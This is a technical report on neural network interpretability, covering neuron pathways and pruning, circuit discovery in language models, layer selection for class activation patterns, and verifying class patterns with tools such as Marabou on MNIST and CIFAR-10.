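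The ranking found influential neurons. When Wang and colleagues set the jointly chosen neurons to 0, one per layer, accuracy fell by 2.40 percentage points in a standard vision transformer and by 26.50 points in one that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Removing the neuron with the largest output in each layer changed accuracy by +0.07 and −2.80 points, so a large output is a poor sign of a large contribution. Doubling the jointly chosen neurons raised accuracy by 2.04 and 7.28 points, which is less surprising given that the search used the correct label to find neurons that favour it.

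To describe a class, Wang and colleagues run the search on 50 images and count how often it selects each neuron. In most layers, the search selects a few neurons far more often than the rest, and classes with similar meanings have similar counts. They also draw a line through the most frequently selected neuron in each layer, though the search may not have selected this combination for any single image.

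Wang and colleagues then tested whether the counts apply to new images. They used 40 images of each class to find its most frequent neurons, then switched off all other neurons in the feed-forward layers for the remaining 10 images. With five neurons left per layer, the network still classified 54.1% of the images correctly, which they take as evidence that most neurons are redundant.

However, the five neurons always came from the test image's correct class, so the choice already contained information about the answer. Choosing them by largest output instead of joint score gave almost the same accuracy, 53.2%. A better comparison would keep the neurons of a wrong class and count how often the network then predicts that class.

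### The objection to paths found by pruning

Learned gates are a form of pruning, a search for a small part of a network that gives the same output as the whole. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, object that this may not be the part the network originally used. Removing a neuron changes the sums in the next layer, which can switch on neurons that were off.

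In the small network, the input (4, −0.5) gives a = 3.5 and b = 4.5. The sum of c is −1, so c is off, and d is 2.5. The score is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, all of it from d. If we remove b, c switches on with a value of 3.5, d switches off, and the score is 7. Raising a's gate to about 1.07 would bring the score back to 7.5. If a second class always scores 5, the prediction doesn't change. Pruning could therefore select a and c as the critical pathway, although c was off in the full network and contributed nothing.

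Khakzar and colleagues pruned VGG16 to 10% of its neurons on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how many of the remaining neurons had been off in the original network. To show what pruning can allow, they built an algorithm that repeatedly removes the neuron with the smallest estimated effect but never removes one that is off. About 69% of the neurons it kept had originally been off.

They designed that algorithm to fail, so we can't infer much about ordinary pruning from the 69% figure. The figure was about 8% for learned gates that start at 1, as in the original method. Gates with random starting values ended up further from the neurons that were originally on. Khakzar and colleagues think the starting value explains why the original study found meaningful pathways. If so, the good results depended on a setting that the pruning objective doesn't require.

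They instead score each neuron by its contribution in the unchanged network and keep the highest-scoring ones. The simpler of their two scores is the absolute value of the neuron's output times the slope of the class score with respect to that output. At (4, −0.5), this gives 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 for b and 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 for d. Neuron a scores 0 because its output doesn't affect the class score while c is off, and c scores 0 because its output is 0. Keeping the top two neurons gives b and d, the ones the network used.

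The other score uses integrated gradients, which raise a layer's outputs from 0 to their actual values and average the slopes along the way. In the example, b scores 7.5 and a scores 0. These add up to 7.5, which is how much the class's score would drop if the whole layer were 0.

Neither score predicts the effect of removing b. The class score then falls by only 0.5, because c switches on and makes up for the rest. This is a reason to ask separately which neurons produced the score and how much it would fall without them.

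To show that contributions select better neurons, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximise the class score while the network is limited to 2% of its neurons. For a photograph of figs, the neurons with the largest contributions produced recognisable figs. Pruned pathways produced something like noise, except when the gates started at 1. The researchers also used the selected neurons to mark important pixels. When they removed those pixels from the training images and retrained the network, accuracy fell about as much as it did when they removed the pixels marked by Grad-CAM, an established method for finding important parts of an image.

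A neuron that is off contributes 0 under these scores, so it never appears in the pathway. This rules out the failure above but omits information that a class pattern contains. The function y = 4x2 holds at (2, 1) only because d is off, and a list of contributing neurons doesn't include d. Such a list therefore can't define a linear region, and we can't use it by itself to prove something about all inputs that resemble the class.

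### Pathways that transfer between inputs of a class

Khakzar and colleagues explain one input at a time. Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, found that the neurons such methods select vary a lot between images of the same class. They therefore trained a second network, GEN-CNP, to select neurons. It receives the outputs of all the classifier's ReLU layers and returns a mask that keeps or removes each neuron. It is trained to preserve the classifier's prediction with as few neurons as possible, and the number it keeps can differ from image to image.

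Lin and colleagues build a pathway for a class by running GEN-CNP on some of the class's images and keeping every neuron it selects in more than a chosen share of them, such as 70%. This is a frequency count like the one in the five-image example. They then apply the pathway to other images of the same class.

The table gives their measure of how much the selections for two images of the same class overlap, in percent.

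| Method | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, ImageNet | VGG-11, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-CNP | 17.99 | 40.24 | 59.96 | 58.04 |
| Gates starting at 1 | 15.64 | 21.72 | 19.36 | 27.38 |
| Output times slope | 9.85 | 19.01 | 18.71 | 14.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.25 | 19.62 | 18.68 | 17.53 |
| Random neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GEN-CNP has the highest overlap in every column, though only narrowly in the first. The exact values are doubtful, because two random selections of 5% of the neurons would overlap by about 2.6%, not 0, so the figures can't be the plain averages over pairs given in the definition. The ImageNet accuracies also look wrong. Lin and colleagues report 99.93% test accuracy for AlexNet on reduced images, while the supplementary material on gates gives 55.81% for AlexNet on ImageNet.

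In the transfer tests on AlexNet and CIFAR-10, the class pathways from GEN-CNP were better at preserving or raising the classifier's confidence than those from the other methods. The number of images used to build a class pathway made little difference. Lin and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and suggest that the neurons relevant to a class are equally relevant for one image or many.

A simpler explanation may be that GEN-CNP has learned a typical mask for each class and returns roughly that mask for any image it recognises. It was trained on the whole training set, and its design passes class information from later layers to earlier ones. A few images would then be enough, and the high overlap would partly reflect GEN-CNP rather than the classifier. Applying the pathway for dogs to pictures of cats would help test this. If the classifier then labelled them as dogs, the mask itself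 would be supplying the class.

### Circuits averaged over prompts

Researchers describe language models in a similar way, with a task in place of a class and prompts in place of images. In one common task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Researchers call the part of the model that accounts for its answers a circuit. To find one, they typically estimate how much the answer would change if they replaced the signal on each connection, for example with the one from an altered prompt. They combine the estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest totals.

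How we combine a connection's effects across prompts can change which connections we keep. Suppose that over ten prompts, one connection has an effect of 10 on a single prompt and 0 on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.8 on all ten. If we have room for only one, we keep the first if we rank by sum (10 against 8) and the second if we rank by median (0.8 against 0).

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures such differences for EAP-IG, a widely used method that estimates effects with integrated gradients. A version of Llama had to complete a range of years with a later year. Switching from the sum to the median while also changing what replaces the original signal reduced the Jaccard index to 0.086, which means that two circuits of equal size share only about 16% of their connections. On the task with the names, EAP-IG and a related method agreed even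 less, with an index of 0.071.

Circuits also change when the method stays the same and only the prompts differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws new sets of prompts from the same source and compares the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small by current standards. It proposes a new method, CEAP. The circuits CEAP found overlapped at least as much as those of EAP-IG, and usually more, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. So part of the instability came from how EAP-IG estimates effects, not from the model.

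Another part comes from mixing different prompts. The same study finds that different sentence templates for a single task activate distinct circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template. The problem also arises when one class contains different kinds of input, where a separate vote for each cluster is a similar remedy.

A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour well on the prompts it came from and still do worse on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses a scale on which the full model scores 1 and a model with every connection ablated scores 0. With 5% of the connections, EAP-IG circuits reached a median of 0.90 on the kind of data they came from. The study measures how well a circuit generalises by scoring it on other variants of the task and subtracting the result from its original score. For example, a circuit that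 scored 0.90 on its own variant and 0.60 on another would have a difference of 0.30.

A description also needs to be specific to its task, because a stable one can apply equally well to every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, were very consistent within a task. But ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own, because most components belonged to the circuits of many tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it.

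Both comparisons would be useful for image classes. The Jaccard index of 0.5 between digits in LeNet is hard to interpret without knowing the index for two random halves of one digit's images. If that were 0.9, the unions would clearly differ by class, but if it were 0.55, most of the apparent difference between digits would come from the choice of images.

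## Choosing which layers to include

The layers a summary covers also affect how specific it is to its class. Early layers of an image network mostly respond to features that many classes share, such as colours and edges, while activations in later layers usually differ more between classes. But a summary of any single layer leaves out most of what happens along a path.

### What one layer shows about paths

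We can draw the small network from the beginning of the report in four columns, from left to right: the inputs x1 and x2, then a and b, then c and d, and finally y. Every line runs from one column to the next, so every path from an input to y passes through c or d.

Suppose we record only c and d. If c is on and d is off, all active paths pass through c, but we can't tell whether they reach it through both a and b, as at (2, 1), or only through a, as at (1, 2). If we record only a and b instead, we can't tell how the paths continue. Both neurons are on at (2, 1) and (4, 1), but paths continue through d only at (4, 1).

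Adding a line directly from a to y, with a weight of 4, changes the score to y = 2c + 3d + 4a. A line like this, which jumps over a layer, is a skip connection.

| Input | a | b | c | d | Score without the skip connection | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the skip connection, the score is 0 whenever c and d are off. The skip connection lets the two inputs have different scores despite having the same pattern in the second layer, because at (1.5, −0.5) it carries a signal directly from a to y. A summary of only c and d would miss this path.

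Residual networks such as ResNet-50 consist of blocks of a few layers. Each block has a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output, so a signal can go through the block or around it. Three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, four of which avoid any given block. If we record only neurons inside a block, we miss the signal that goes around it. In the standard design, a ReLU follows each addition, and the pattern recorded there reflects both signals, though we can't tell which of them switched a neuron on.

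Transformers also add the output of each part to a running total, called the residual stream, but no activation function acts on the total. We can record the neurons in the feed-forward parts, but some of the signal bypasses them, and this signal can matter. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of convolutional networks by Fel and colleagues, which found that simple features travel along skip connections and remain available throughout the network.

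### How differences between classes change with depth

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the channels in each layer of VGG-16 favour particular classes of CIFAR-10. They averaged each channel's output over the images of each class and calculated the standard deviation of the ten averages, which is 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes. After normalisation, the standard deviation was larger on average in later layers. They say that most channels in these layers respond mainly to one class, but they don't give a number.

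They used three tests to find out which class a channel serves:

- **Mean activation:** the average size of the channel's output for images of each class.
- **Contribution index:** how steeply the class's score changes with the channel's outputs, added up over all positions without regard to sign.
- **Activation maximisation:** an artificial image, adjusted step by step to make the channel's output as large as possible, which a person then inspects.

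In one late layer, the channels with the highest mean activation for cats also had the highest contribution index for cats. The artificial images for the top three channels looked like cats, and the results for dogs were similar. Only colour maps show this agreement, so we can't tell how close it was.

Yu and colleagues then built a smaller network for each class. They kept the early layers whole because they assumed all classes need them. In each of the last six convolutional layers, they kept only the 52 of 512 channels (about 10%) with the highest product of mean activation and contribution index. They set the biases of the output layer to 0 and did not retrain anything.

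On average, these networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and 11.0% of the others. The cat network accepted the smallest share of its own class, 95%. False acceptances ranged from 9.1% for dogs to 12.6% for cars. The network shrank from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes, but keeping fewer than 10% of the channels caused a severe drop in accuracy.

With an 11.0% false-positive rate, about half of such a network's acceptances would be wrong if ten classes were equally common. Given 1,000 images from each class, it would accept 986 of its own class and 990 of the other 9,000. Yu and colleagues also describe the channels of different classes as almost exclusive, but they don't report the overlap. A small overlap would not be surprising, since even two random selections of 52 from 512 channels would share only about five. The experiment also doesn't show that the early layers have to stay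 whole, because they didn't try cutting those layers in the same way.

Newer measurements mostly confirm that classes become easier to separate with depth, but not in every network. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, trained simple linear classifiers to recognise the class from the outputs of successive stages of a network. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the classifiers' accuracy rose with depth and with training. In a small vision transformer, and in versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks, the early blocks separated the classes better at first and then worse as training continued. A layer that separates classes well halfway through training may therefore be a poor choice in the finished network.

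Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, trained a separate linear classifier for each ImageNet class at each layer of several larger networks. In the transformer classifier ViT, accuracy changed smoothly from layer to layer. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it often jumped. In an extreme case, accuracy for pizza reached 100% in an early layer, fell to 50% for a few layers and then spiked repeatedly. Accuracy also peaked in different layers for different classes.

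The individual jumps may be partly chance, because Mahaut and Baroni tested on only 10% of the ImageNet validation images, or about five per class. However, ViT gave smooth results in the same test, and ConvNeXt was also irregular when they compared, without a classifier, which images each layer represents similarly. A single ConvNeXt layer may therefore suit some classes and not others.

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled each neuron in four vision transformers with the word that best fits the images that activate it most. Colours were the most common kind of label in the first layer, where one transformer had 19 neurons labelled "green". Colour labels had almost disappeared by the last layer, and objects, plants and animals dominated the late layers. A summary of an early layer may therefore mostly describe the typical colours of a class.

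Language models show a similar trend. *CLUE* (2025) compared internal activations for correct and incorrect answers. The two groups largely overlapped in shallow layers, began to separate in the middle layers and formed compact clusters in the final layers.

### The last hidden layer

The last hidden layer takes the least computation to summarise and is the easiest to relate to the output. In a plain network, each neuron in this layer adds its output, multiplied by one weight, to a class's score. A summary of the layer can therefore show which neurons directly raise or lower that score.

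The prediction depends on differences between scores, so we should compare a neuron's weights across classes. A neuron with a weight of 3 to "cat" and 3 to "dog" raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which of the two is higher. In a transformer, this comparison is only approximate, because the network usually rescales the whole residual stream after the last feed-forward neurons add to it and before computing the scores. A neuron's effect therefore also depends on everything else in the stream.

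The main danger is that the last layer makes a class look more uniform than it is. In a long-trained classifier, its outputs become nearly the same for all training inputs of a class, an effect called neural collapse. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the best possible solutions for such networks are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth increases. Two kinds of image in a class can therefore take different routes through the early layers and still look alike at the end.

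*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) studied fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons. The ratio of within-class spread to between-class spread fell from layer to layer. The paper also counted the neurons in the last hidden layer that were off for every training image of a class.

| Dataset | Off for a whole class before training (average) | Off for a whole class after training (average) | Off for some whole classes but not all, after training |
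|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 26% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 29% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 24% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 56% | Almost 100% |

A unanimous vote would mark all the neurons in the third column as off. Many of these marks help to distinguish classes, because most of these neurons are on for some images of other classes. But even with random weights, 14% to 21% of the neurons are off for an entire class (second column). A large number of fixed neurons is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the class.

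The last layer also seems to be a poor place to look for groups within a class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class into random halves and compared the correlations between the neurons' outputs in the two halves. On MNIST, the difference between halves of one class rose during training from 1% to 72% of the difference between classes. The correlations in one half therefore predicted those in the other poorly, although the study used only one random split for each trained network.

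### One middle layer

Instead of asking what the inputs of a class have in common in a layer, we can ask which neuron states in that layer are enough to identify the prediction. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* finds such layer rules with a decision tree:

1. Record the on/off states of one layer for many inputs, along with the network's predictions.
2. Train a decision tree that asks about one neuron at a time and tries to separate the predicted classes.
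3. Turn each branch that ends in a class into a rule, such as "neuron 4 on and neuron 9 off".
4. Discard any rule that also fits a recorded input with a different prediction, and rank the rest by how many inputs they fit.
5. If a proof is needed, check the rule with a verifier.

The tree selects neurons that separate predictions, so it is unlikely to include neurons that have the same state in every class. It can also produce several rules for one class, which a vote cannot do.

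The study illustrates the method with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The table adds the states of the second hidden layer, which follow from the weights.

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on, off | on, off | 1 |
| (1, −1) | on, off | on, off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on, on | on, off | 1 |
| (4, 3) | on, on | off, on | 2 |
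| (0, 1) | off, on | off, on | 2 |

In the first hidden layer, the tree finds the rule "on, off" for class 1, which fits two of the three inputs. No rule for this layer can include the third, (1, 0), because (4, 3) has the same pattern but a different prediction. In the second layer, "on, off" fits all three inputs, but this rule does little more than restate the prediction, and it doesn't show that (1, 0) had a different pattern in the first layer. For this reason, the study warns against choosing a layer too close to the output.

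The effect of depth was less regular in a larger test. The study extracted rules from a network for ACAS XU, a system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the dataset contained 384,221 inputs. The table shows the rules for the advice "clear of conflict" in the first five layers.

| Hidden layer | Number of rules | Inputs that fit the largest rule |
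|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,147 |

Layer 5 has the fewest rules and by far the largest one, but layer 2 does better than layers 3 and 4. The largest rule in layer 5 also covers many different paths to that layer. The study extracted 3,600 different patterns of the preceding layers from 5,532 of the inputs that fit this rule.

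A rule in the middle of a network can divide a difficult proof into two parts. The first shows that all inputs in a region satisfy the rule, and the second shows that the rule guarantees the output. Proving one property of the ACAS XU network this way took 7 minutes instead of 31. But the original rule was too weak for the proof, and the final version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

Rules can also save computation. In the study's MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the calculation stopped at the first pooling layer whenever an input fitted a reliable rule. This reduced the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Stopping at the second pooling layer saved less time but reduced accuracy less.

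A layer rule can mislead if we read it as an account of how the network works. It gives neuron states that are sufficient for a prediction, but those neurons may contribute little to the score. The on/off states of middle layers may also leave out more information than those of the last layer, since accuracy dipped when Jung and colleagues replaced middle-layer outputs with on/off values.

### All layers together

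A summary must include every layer to show which complete paths are active, and only a full pattern determines the linear function. Including every layer also lowers coverage the most, because an input has to agree in every layer to match. If each of four layers covers 95% of a class, the combined pattern may cover as little as 80%.

Layers of different sizes create another problem. A convolutional layer with 65,536 units has 128 times as many neurons as a last hidden layer with 512. If we measure similarity by the number of neurons that differ, the convolutional layer largely determines the result. We can avoid this by calculating the share of differing neurons separately for each layer, or by giving each layer one entry, as cluster paths do. Researchers who described classes in the large network VGG-19 recorded only its fully connected layers, which saves space but doesn't show the paths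 through the convolutional layers.

Adding layers can help detect unfamiliar images. *HAct* (2023) summarises a layer's outputs with histograms. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, combining the final dense layer with one of the last two convolutional layers worked better than using any single layer. But an added layer may not help. *Catalyst* (2026) found that statistics from the first three of ResNet-50's four stages overlapped heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images, while the last stage separated them better. Both methods use the sizes of outputs, so results may differ for on/off patterns.

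A list of active paths through all layers can also give too much weight to layers that do little. Mahaut and Baroni cite earlier work that found blocks of neighbouring layers with very similar outputs, and some of these layers could be removed with little effect on performance.

### Comparing layers on the same inputs

If more than one choice of layers could answer the question, we can compare them by measurement:

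1. Divide the inputs of every class into three groups, one to build the summaries, one to compare the layers and one for the final test.
2. Build a class pattern for each layer from the first group, using the same δ, and join these patterns into one for all layers.
3. Repeat the vote on two random halves of the first group, and count how many fixed neurons get the same mark in both.
4. Measure coverage and false matches on the second group, and list the false matches by class.
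5. Choose a layer or combination, and measure it once more on the third group.

In an example with invented numbers, a network has three hidden layers of 200 neurons each and ten classes, and δ is 0.99. The second group contains 1,000 images of the class we want to describe and 9,000 images of other classes.

| Layer | Fixed neurons | Same mark in both halves | Coverage, first group | Coverage, second group | False matches | Share of matches that belong to the class |
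|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 39 | 97% | 96% | 7,200 | 12% |
| Middle | 70 | 67 | 90% | 87% | 270 | 76% |
| Last | 110 | 97 | 94% | 85% | 90 | 90% |
| All three | 220 | 203 | 84% | 74% | 18 | 98% |

Coverage and stable marks are not enough to choose a layer. The early layer has the highest coverage and the most stable marks, but 80% of the images from other classes also match its pattern. Most of its 40 fixed neurons probably have the same state in every class. We could confirm this by taking a vote on all classes together.

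A simple measure of separation is the coverage minus the share of other images that match. This gives 96 − 80 = 16 points for the early layer, 87 − 3 = 84 for the middle layer, 85 − 1 = 84 for the last layer and about 74 for all three together. The middle and last layers tie on this measure. The last layer has fewer false matches, but its marks are less stable and its coverage falls by nine points on new images, compared with three for the middle layer.

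The breakdown of false matches by class can change this assessment. The middle layer's 270 false matches come to 30 per class if they are spread evenly over the nine other classes. If they all come from one similar class, 27% of that class's images match, and the pattern distinguishes the two classes poorly.

Comparing layers at the same δ is also not entirely fair, because their coverage differs. We can also adjust δ for each layer so that every layer covers, say, 85% of the class in the second group, and then compare their false matches.

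For the residual stream of a transformer, which has no on/off states, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) divides the distance between the average activations of two classes by the spread within them. The distance alone is misleading because early layers tend to have a large spread. A similar ratio for patterns is the average number of neurons that differ between images of different classes, divided by the average number that differ between images of the same class. In the invented example, the ratio would be 1.1 in the early layer if these averages were 22 and 20, and 4 in the last layer if they were 60 and 15.

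With many layers to choose from, the best result is probably partly luck, so the procedure needs a third group. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a language model using only training data, so the final evaluation data don't affect the choice. It divides the training data into five parts, tests each part with a detector built from the other four, and chooses the earliest layer with the highest score.

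We should also run the comparison for several classes before choosing one layer for all of them, especially in a network like ConvNeXt. Running it on the same network with random weights shows how much of the coverage and agreement would exist without training.

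## Proving that inputs matching the class pattern receive the class

We measure coverage and false matches by running a limited number of inputs through the network. An input we didn't run could match the class pattern and still get a different class. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers every matching input. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, or for a matching input that gets a different class.

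### Why a match proves nothing by itself

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2). The score of class A is h1, and the score of class B is h2.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Full pattern | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | (1, 1) | A |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | (1, 1) | B |

Two inputs with the same full pattern can get different classes, as in the small network. If the recorded inputs of class A are (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 1), the vote marks both neurons as on at every threshold δ, and all three inputs match the pattern. The input (1, 3) also matches, but it gets a different class. Changing δ can't exclude it, because the pattern already fixes every neuron. The class depends on which output is larger, and the pattern records only that both are positive.

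Another neuron could supply the missing comparison between x1 and x2. Suppose the network also has h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with a weight of 0 to both scores. This neuron is on exactly when x1 > x2. The pattern for class A becomes (1, 1, 1), and any input that matches it has x1 > x2 > 0, so A has the higher score. The proof depends on h3 even though h3 doesn't affect either score.

### Three properties to prove

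Geng and colleagues define three properties that a verifier can check for class patterns. They have longer names for them, but these will do here:

- **Class guarantee:** for every input that matches the pattern, the class has a higher score than any other class.
- **Local guarantee:** the same holds for every matching input within a distance ε (epsilon) of a chosen input. The distance between two images is the largest difference at any one pixel. With ε = 0.1, all pixels may change at once, each by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
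- **No overlap:** no input matches the patterns of two classes.

A class guarantee implies the local guarantee for every ε. If two classes both have a class guarantee, their patterns can't overlap, because an input that matched both would need each class's score to be higher than the other's. But two patterns can fail to overlap without both classes having a guarantee. In the network with three neurons, the patterns (1, \*, \*) for A and (0, \*, \*) for B can't overlap, since h1 can't be on and off at once, yet the input (1, 3) matches the pattern for A and gets class B.

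Ordinary robustness requires every input within ε of the chosen one to get the same class. The local guarantee is weaker because it covers only those that also match the pattern. With ε = 2, the inputs around (3, 1) include (1, 3), which gets the other class, so the network isn't robust there. The local guarantee for the pattern (1, 1, 1) still holds because (1, 3) doesn't match it.

A property can also hold because no input matches the pattern. Suppose a class consists of (−1, 2), (−1, −2) and (3, 1), with the patterns (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). At δ = 0.6, the vote gives (0, 1, 1). To match it, an input would need x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 and x1 > x2, which is impossible. A verifier would confirm that every match receives class A and also class B, so a proof is only useful together with the pattern's coverage.

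### How fixed neurons help a verifier

A proof has to hold for every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). Verifiers usually search the region for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and if they can show that none exists, the property is proved. Geng and colleagues use a verifier called Marabou. It can return a guarantee, a counterexample or no conclusion, for instance because it ran out of time (*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, 2025).

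The difficulty comes from ReLU. A neuron with sum z and output v is either on (z ≥ 0 and v = z) or off (z ≤ 0 and v = 0), and solvers allow z = 0 in both cases because the output is the same. Once we fix each neuron's case, the network is linear, and a counterexample must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which is routine to solve. The pattern (1, 1, 1) requires x1 > x2, but a counterexample would also need x2 ≥ x1 so that A does not have the higher score. No input satisfies both, so the proof is complete.

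The verifier may have to consider both cases, on and off, for each free neuron, but the class pattern removes one case for every neuron it fixes. In Marabou, Geng and colleagues replace the rule v = max(z, 0) with v = z and z ≥ 0 for each neuron that the pattern marks as on. Their MNIST network has 1,024 hidden neurons. A pattern that fixes 751 of them leaves 273 free and reduces the number of conceivable combinations from 2^1024 to 2^273.

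That is still far too many to try one by one, but verifiers can rule out large groups of combinations together. They calculate the range of each neuron's sum in the region, and if the sum can't change sign, they only have to consider one case for that neuron. Fixing one neuron's sign often narrows the ranges of neurons in later layers enough to fix their signs too.

A competition gives indirect evidence that the number of undecided neurons affects how hard a network is to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe Relusplitter, a set of tasks built by rewriting the networks in old tasks to make them harder for the verifier. Each rewritten network computes the same function as the original, but neurons that had only one possible state in the region can now take both.

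Fixing more neurons in a pattern also leaves fewer matching inputs, and so fewer possible counterexamples. Any input that matches the pattern still matches when some of the fixed neurons are freed, so a counterexample to the stricter pattern is also a counterexample to the looser one. Fixing more neurons therefore never invalidates a guarantee, but each additional fixed neuron may exclude ordinary members of the class.

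### Results on MNIST

Most earlier work tried to prove ordinary robustness around individual images, but such proofs rarely cover new images. The smallest distance between two MNIST images of the same digit is well above 0.05, the largest radius (ε) used for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 and the closest training image of that digit, which are 0.5294 apart according to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. The network classifies an altered image within 0.2 of the training image as an 8. Any region around the training image large enough to include the test image would also include this altered image, so no proof of ordinary robustness around the training image could cover the test image.

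Geng and colleagues proved that every image in the input space that matches the pattern for the digit 1 receives that class, however far it is from the training images. They took the pattern from the vote at δ = 0.99 and used Marabou to rule out each of the other nine digits. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%).

The proof adds little for a single test image, because we can run the network and see its prediction. It is useful for all the other matching images, which nobody has run through the network. The 959 matches show that the region includes many real digits.

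With a unanimous vote (δ = 1), the digit 1 pattern matches 1,124 (99%) of the test images, but the guarantee fails. Near the image from the earlier example, with ε = 0.2, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine other digits. It found counterexamples for some of the rest and reached the ten-minute limit on others.

The overlap results support the same conclusion. At δ = 1, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that matches both patterns for any pair of digits. Two class guarantees would rule out such an overlap, so at most one of the ten digits could have a guarantee at this threshold. Marabou found counterexamples for the digit 1, so that digit has no guarantee. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no two patterns overlap. Some pairs can't overlap because their patterns have opposite marks on some neuron, and Marabou proved the rest.

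They also tested the local guarantee on seven 2021 competition images for which ordinary robustness was known to fail. Six of the tests used the network with four layers of 256 neurons, and the seventh used one with six such layers.

| Threshold δ | ε | Images with a local guarantee against all nine other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 of 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 7 of 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 6 of 7 |

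For the image used with the six-layer network, Marabou ran out of time on all nine other digits at δ = 1. At δ = 0.99, which fixes more neurons, it finished all nine proofs, even though each pixel could change by six times as much.

These results don't make the network more robust. It still misclassifies the altered images found at small ε, but the local guarantee excludes them because they don't match the pattern. To use the guarantee in practice, we would have to check each new image against the pattern and decide what to do with those that don't match, as the runtime monitors described earlier do.

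### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used a smaller threshold because a unanimous vote gave no usable pattern. They again tested seven images for which ordinary robustness was known to fail, and allowed Marabou 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many local guarantees Marabou proved.

| ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
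| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper emphasises the result of 3 out of 7 at ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.90. This ε is ten times the smallest in the table, so each of the 3,072 input values has a range ten times as wide, and the region around the image is 10^3072 times as large. But that figure is for the whole region, and the part that matches the pattern could be much smaller.

Each of these proofs also rules out only one wrong class. Following the competition, Geng and colleagues tested each image against the class with the next number, so a proof for an image of class 8 rules out class 9 but no other wrong class. A full local guarantee would need nine such proofs for each image.

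The definition also doesn't require the chosen image to match the pattern. The network only has to classify it correctly. If the image doesn't match, the region may contain few inputs or none, which may make the proof easy. The paper doesn't give the coverage of its CIFAR-10 patterns, but on MNIST only 7.8% of the test images matched their class's pattern at δ = 0.90, so a chosen image could easily fail to match.

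One entry in the table is too low and should be at least 4. For two images at δ = 0.95, Marabou ran out of time at ε = 0.024 but found a proof at ε = 0.12. That proof also covers ε = 0.024, because the larger region contains the smaller one. A timeout is therefore weak evidence about whether a property holds, since the solver may only have tried cases in an unlucky order.

### Searching for a minimal pattern

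A voted pattern may fix many neurons that the proof doesn't need, and each of them can exclude members of the class. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues look for patterns in which every mark is necessary. Their basic method, Coarsen, has four steps:

1. Start with the voted pattern and ask the verifier to prove the guarantee. If it finds a counterexample, stop, because freeing neurons can't repair the pattern.
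2. Free one fixed neuron.
3. Ask the verifier again. If it still proves the guarantee, leave the neuron free. Otherwise, restore its mark.
4. Do the same for each remaining fixed neuron.

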